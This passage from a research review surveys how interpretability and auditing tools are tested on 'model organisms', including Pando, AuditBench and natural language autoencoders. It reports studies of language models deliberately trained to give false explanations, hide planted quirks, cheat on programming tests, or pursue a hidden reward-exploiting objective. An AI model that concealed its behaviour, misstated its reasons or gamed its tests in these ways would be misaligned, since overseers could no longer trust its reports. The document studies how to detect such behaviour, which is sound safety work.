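Researchers can test tools on many problems by training a different known rule into each of hundreds of language models. *Pando* does this with 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each model reads a description with ten fields, such as a car's colour, year and horsepower, and answers yes or no. A randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields determines the answer.

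The models fall into three groups. Some learned to give their true rule as the reason for each answer, some learned to give a false rule based on other fields, and some learned only to answer. This design addresses a common weakness in such tests. If a model will reveal its rule when asked, a tool that looks inside it may seem useful without adding anything. The paper expresses this as a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions of the model's answers:

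gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here, *I* is the information the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new question, beyond what the examples and the model's stated reason give. If the stated reason is complete and correct, *I* is zero and no tool can help.

In the test, GPT-5.1 saw ten of a model's answers, along with one tool's output for the same ten inputs, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's other answers. These are the average accuracies:

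| Information in addition to the ten answers | No reason trained | True reason trained | False reason trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

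RelP is a gradient method that uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens translates a model's internal activations into words. When the models gave no reason or a false one, the two gradient methods improved on the black-box baseline by about 3 to 5 points. The other tools made almost no difference.

Part of the gradient methods' lead depends on the choice of baseline. A simple program that took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten answers scored between 76.3% and 78.5%, about as well as the plain gradient, without using the model's internals. The program relied on the rule being a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know, but the result shows that a better black-box method can remove much of a tool's apparent advantage.

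The gradient methods helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. When no reason was stated, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6% to 78.4%. Much of this gain did not carry over to the predictions because the thresholds, such as the exact horsepower at which the answer changes, were still hard to recover.

An analysis of how each tool's importance scores varied across fields in 80 of the models suggests why the other tools failed. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the plain gradient's, but at most 2.3% for the other tools. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which field was being scored, so a field such as colour might get a high score in every model, whether or not the model used it. The watermark heatmaps had a similar fault.

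The paper also gives some evidence about tuning. The researchers had a coding agent try 78 ways of improving the procedure, using only car-purchase models that gave no reasons. The final version beat RelP by 2.0 points on those models, 1.4 points in the other scenarios and 0.8 points on models that gave false reasons. These differences are within the margin of error, but in the direction we would expect if some of the gain was specific to the models used for tuning.

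### The same quirk, trained in different ways

Researchers usually add a known behaviour to a finished language model by training it further on a narrow set of examples, which can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 such models with the originals. They ran both versions on ordinary web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the result for each of the first five tokens. When they translated these differences into words, the words often revealed the topic of the extra training, even though the web text was unrelated. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they included "culinary". An AI agent with this information identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat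 with the models.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether a tool's measured performance depends on how the test model was trained. They gave each small language model one of three quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk, adjusting the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Without this step, a tool might find some quirks more easily just because those models showed them more often.

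The scores still varied widely among the 61 models. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers asked it about models that were processing text unrelated to the quirk:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Oracle's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Examples built into the original training data | 10.8% |
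| Learned from the outputs of another model with the quirk | 16.3% |

The second method is the most realistic of the seven because it changes the data in one of the model's original training stages. It was nearly always one of the two hardest for both the oracle and steering, which adds the difference between the two models' activations while the model writes. One exception was the logit lens result on the Italian food quirk.

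Other results did not carry over from one case to the next. The ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues found removed most of the traces, lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. A tool's score on a single model therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to the tool.

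### When training damages the model

The evidence is mixed on whether realistic models are harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a test model should show the planted behaviour and otherwise remain as capable and natural as the original, but many do not. The *Pando* models they examined had kept 86% of the original's score for chat quality and only 47% for the naturalness of their reasoning. When they retrained 80 of these models with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, both scores largely recovered. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

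They found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The better a model did on a general knowledge test, the more clearly the logit lens showed its quirk, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The most realistic training method often made quirks harder to find, yet models that behaved more like the original were easier to read with the logit lens. These findings are compatible because they use different measures of realism. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between the three quirks, and it does not show that damage causes the lower scores.

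Wang and colleagues also planted three shortcuts that closely resemble dataset artifacts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions in which a patient's description predicted the answer: women had rheumatoid arthritis, young patients received aggressive treatment and Asian patients received low doses. They confirmed reliance by removing the patient's gender, age or race from the question. To limit the damage, they then averaged the trained weights with the original ones:

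W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained)

For one model with the age shortcut, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the shortcut at full strength and brought the model's medical accuracy closer to the original's. At 0.6 the shortcut became too weak.

An AI auditor then tried to identify the shortcut in 163 of these models. It started with ten answers from cases where the shortcut applied, which is a substantial hint. It was best at finding race and worst at age. With race, an internal tool revealed more about the shortcut in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy. With gender, the tool revealed less in models that had kept more of their chat quality. These results support testing several kinds of model, but they do not show that more natural models are consistently easier or harder to audit.

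### Searching without knowing the behaviour

Some tests come closer to a real search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 behaviours into 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

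With ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which has another model write many openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little. The comparison favours black-box tools, because these could try new inputs during the search, while the sparse autoencoder tool reported on 50 fixed prompts. The success rates also do not account for false alarms, because a run with nine wrong guesses still counted as a success if the tenth was right, and every model had a planted behaviour.

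In the paper's main example of a helpful sparse autoencoder, the agent detected a model's scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. However, the researchers had used that model, along with 11 others, while developing their tools, so the example does not meet the second premise. In another case, the model was cheating on programming tests. The sparse autoencoder produced relevant features, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent did not know what to do with them. It asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

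People have also succeeded in a blinded search. In a 2025 auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams found a language model's hidden objective of exploiting the system that rewarded it. The result is encouraging, but the game involved only one objective, and the teams knew they were looking for a problem.

### Which lessons apply to dataset artifacts?

Unlike a trained-in quirk, a dataset artifact is something a classifier learns along with the rest of its task, so there is usually no otherwise identical model without it. Comparing a fine-tuned BERT with the original would show everything the fine-tuned model had learned about NLI, including any reliance on negation. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing a model with its predecessor, so those results probably overstate how well the tools would work on artifacts.

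The warning about added quirks applies more to tests like Lee and colleagues', where researchers train a trigger word into a finished language model, than to planted artifacts such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which are in the main training data from the start. Concealment is also less relevant to artifacts, because nobody trains an image classifier to hide its reliance on a watermark. Developers can often search the training data for cues, which makes the black-box baseline stronger.

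Two recommendations do carry over. When researchers compare a tool across several models, those models should rely on the cue to the same degree, since a stronger shortcut is easier to find. Researchers should also include a control model, because *Pando* shows that tools for language models can be as insensitive as heatmaps to what a model has learned.

### Artifacts that nobody had listed

The most direct evidence comes from cases in which a tool exposed an artifact that researchers did not already know about. One such case involves the training data of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of this model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a pair of language models. The first describes an activation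 h in ordinary words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The researchers trained them together to reduce the error

‖h − reconstruction(description(h))‖²

In the conversations that switched language, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. In one example, the user mentioned vodka, which might have explained the Russian, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Signs of translation in these prompts could predict a foreign-language answer, so the correlation is an artifact in the usual sense.

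Finding the faulty data strongly supports the explanation. Retraining the model without those examples and seeing whether the behaviour disappears would confirm it most directly. The case is also easier than a search for a completely unknown problem, because the strange answers had already alerted the researchers before the tool helped them find the cause.

They needed the independent check because such descriptions can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions sometimes include false details, though usually on the right theme. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more extreme case, in which a system whose training started from implausible descriptions reconstructed activations almost as accurately as usual, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

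Other discoveries, such as the aeroplane padding and the final periods, began without an obvious symptom. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the padding with an edit, and Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed the periods by checking the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also describes finding dataset faults as a possible use for sparse autoencoders. By contrast, most of the NLI cues that *UNMASK* confirmed were versions of cues already on the list.

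These cases show that tools can help find unlisted artifacts, but they do not give a success rate. Researchers are more likely to publish a search that found something than one that did not. To estimate the rate, they would have to record every model they searched and every lead they tested, including the leads that did not reveal an artifact.
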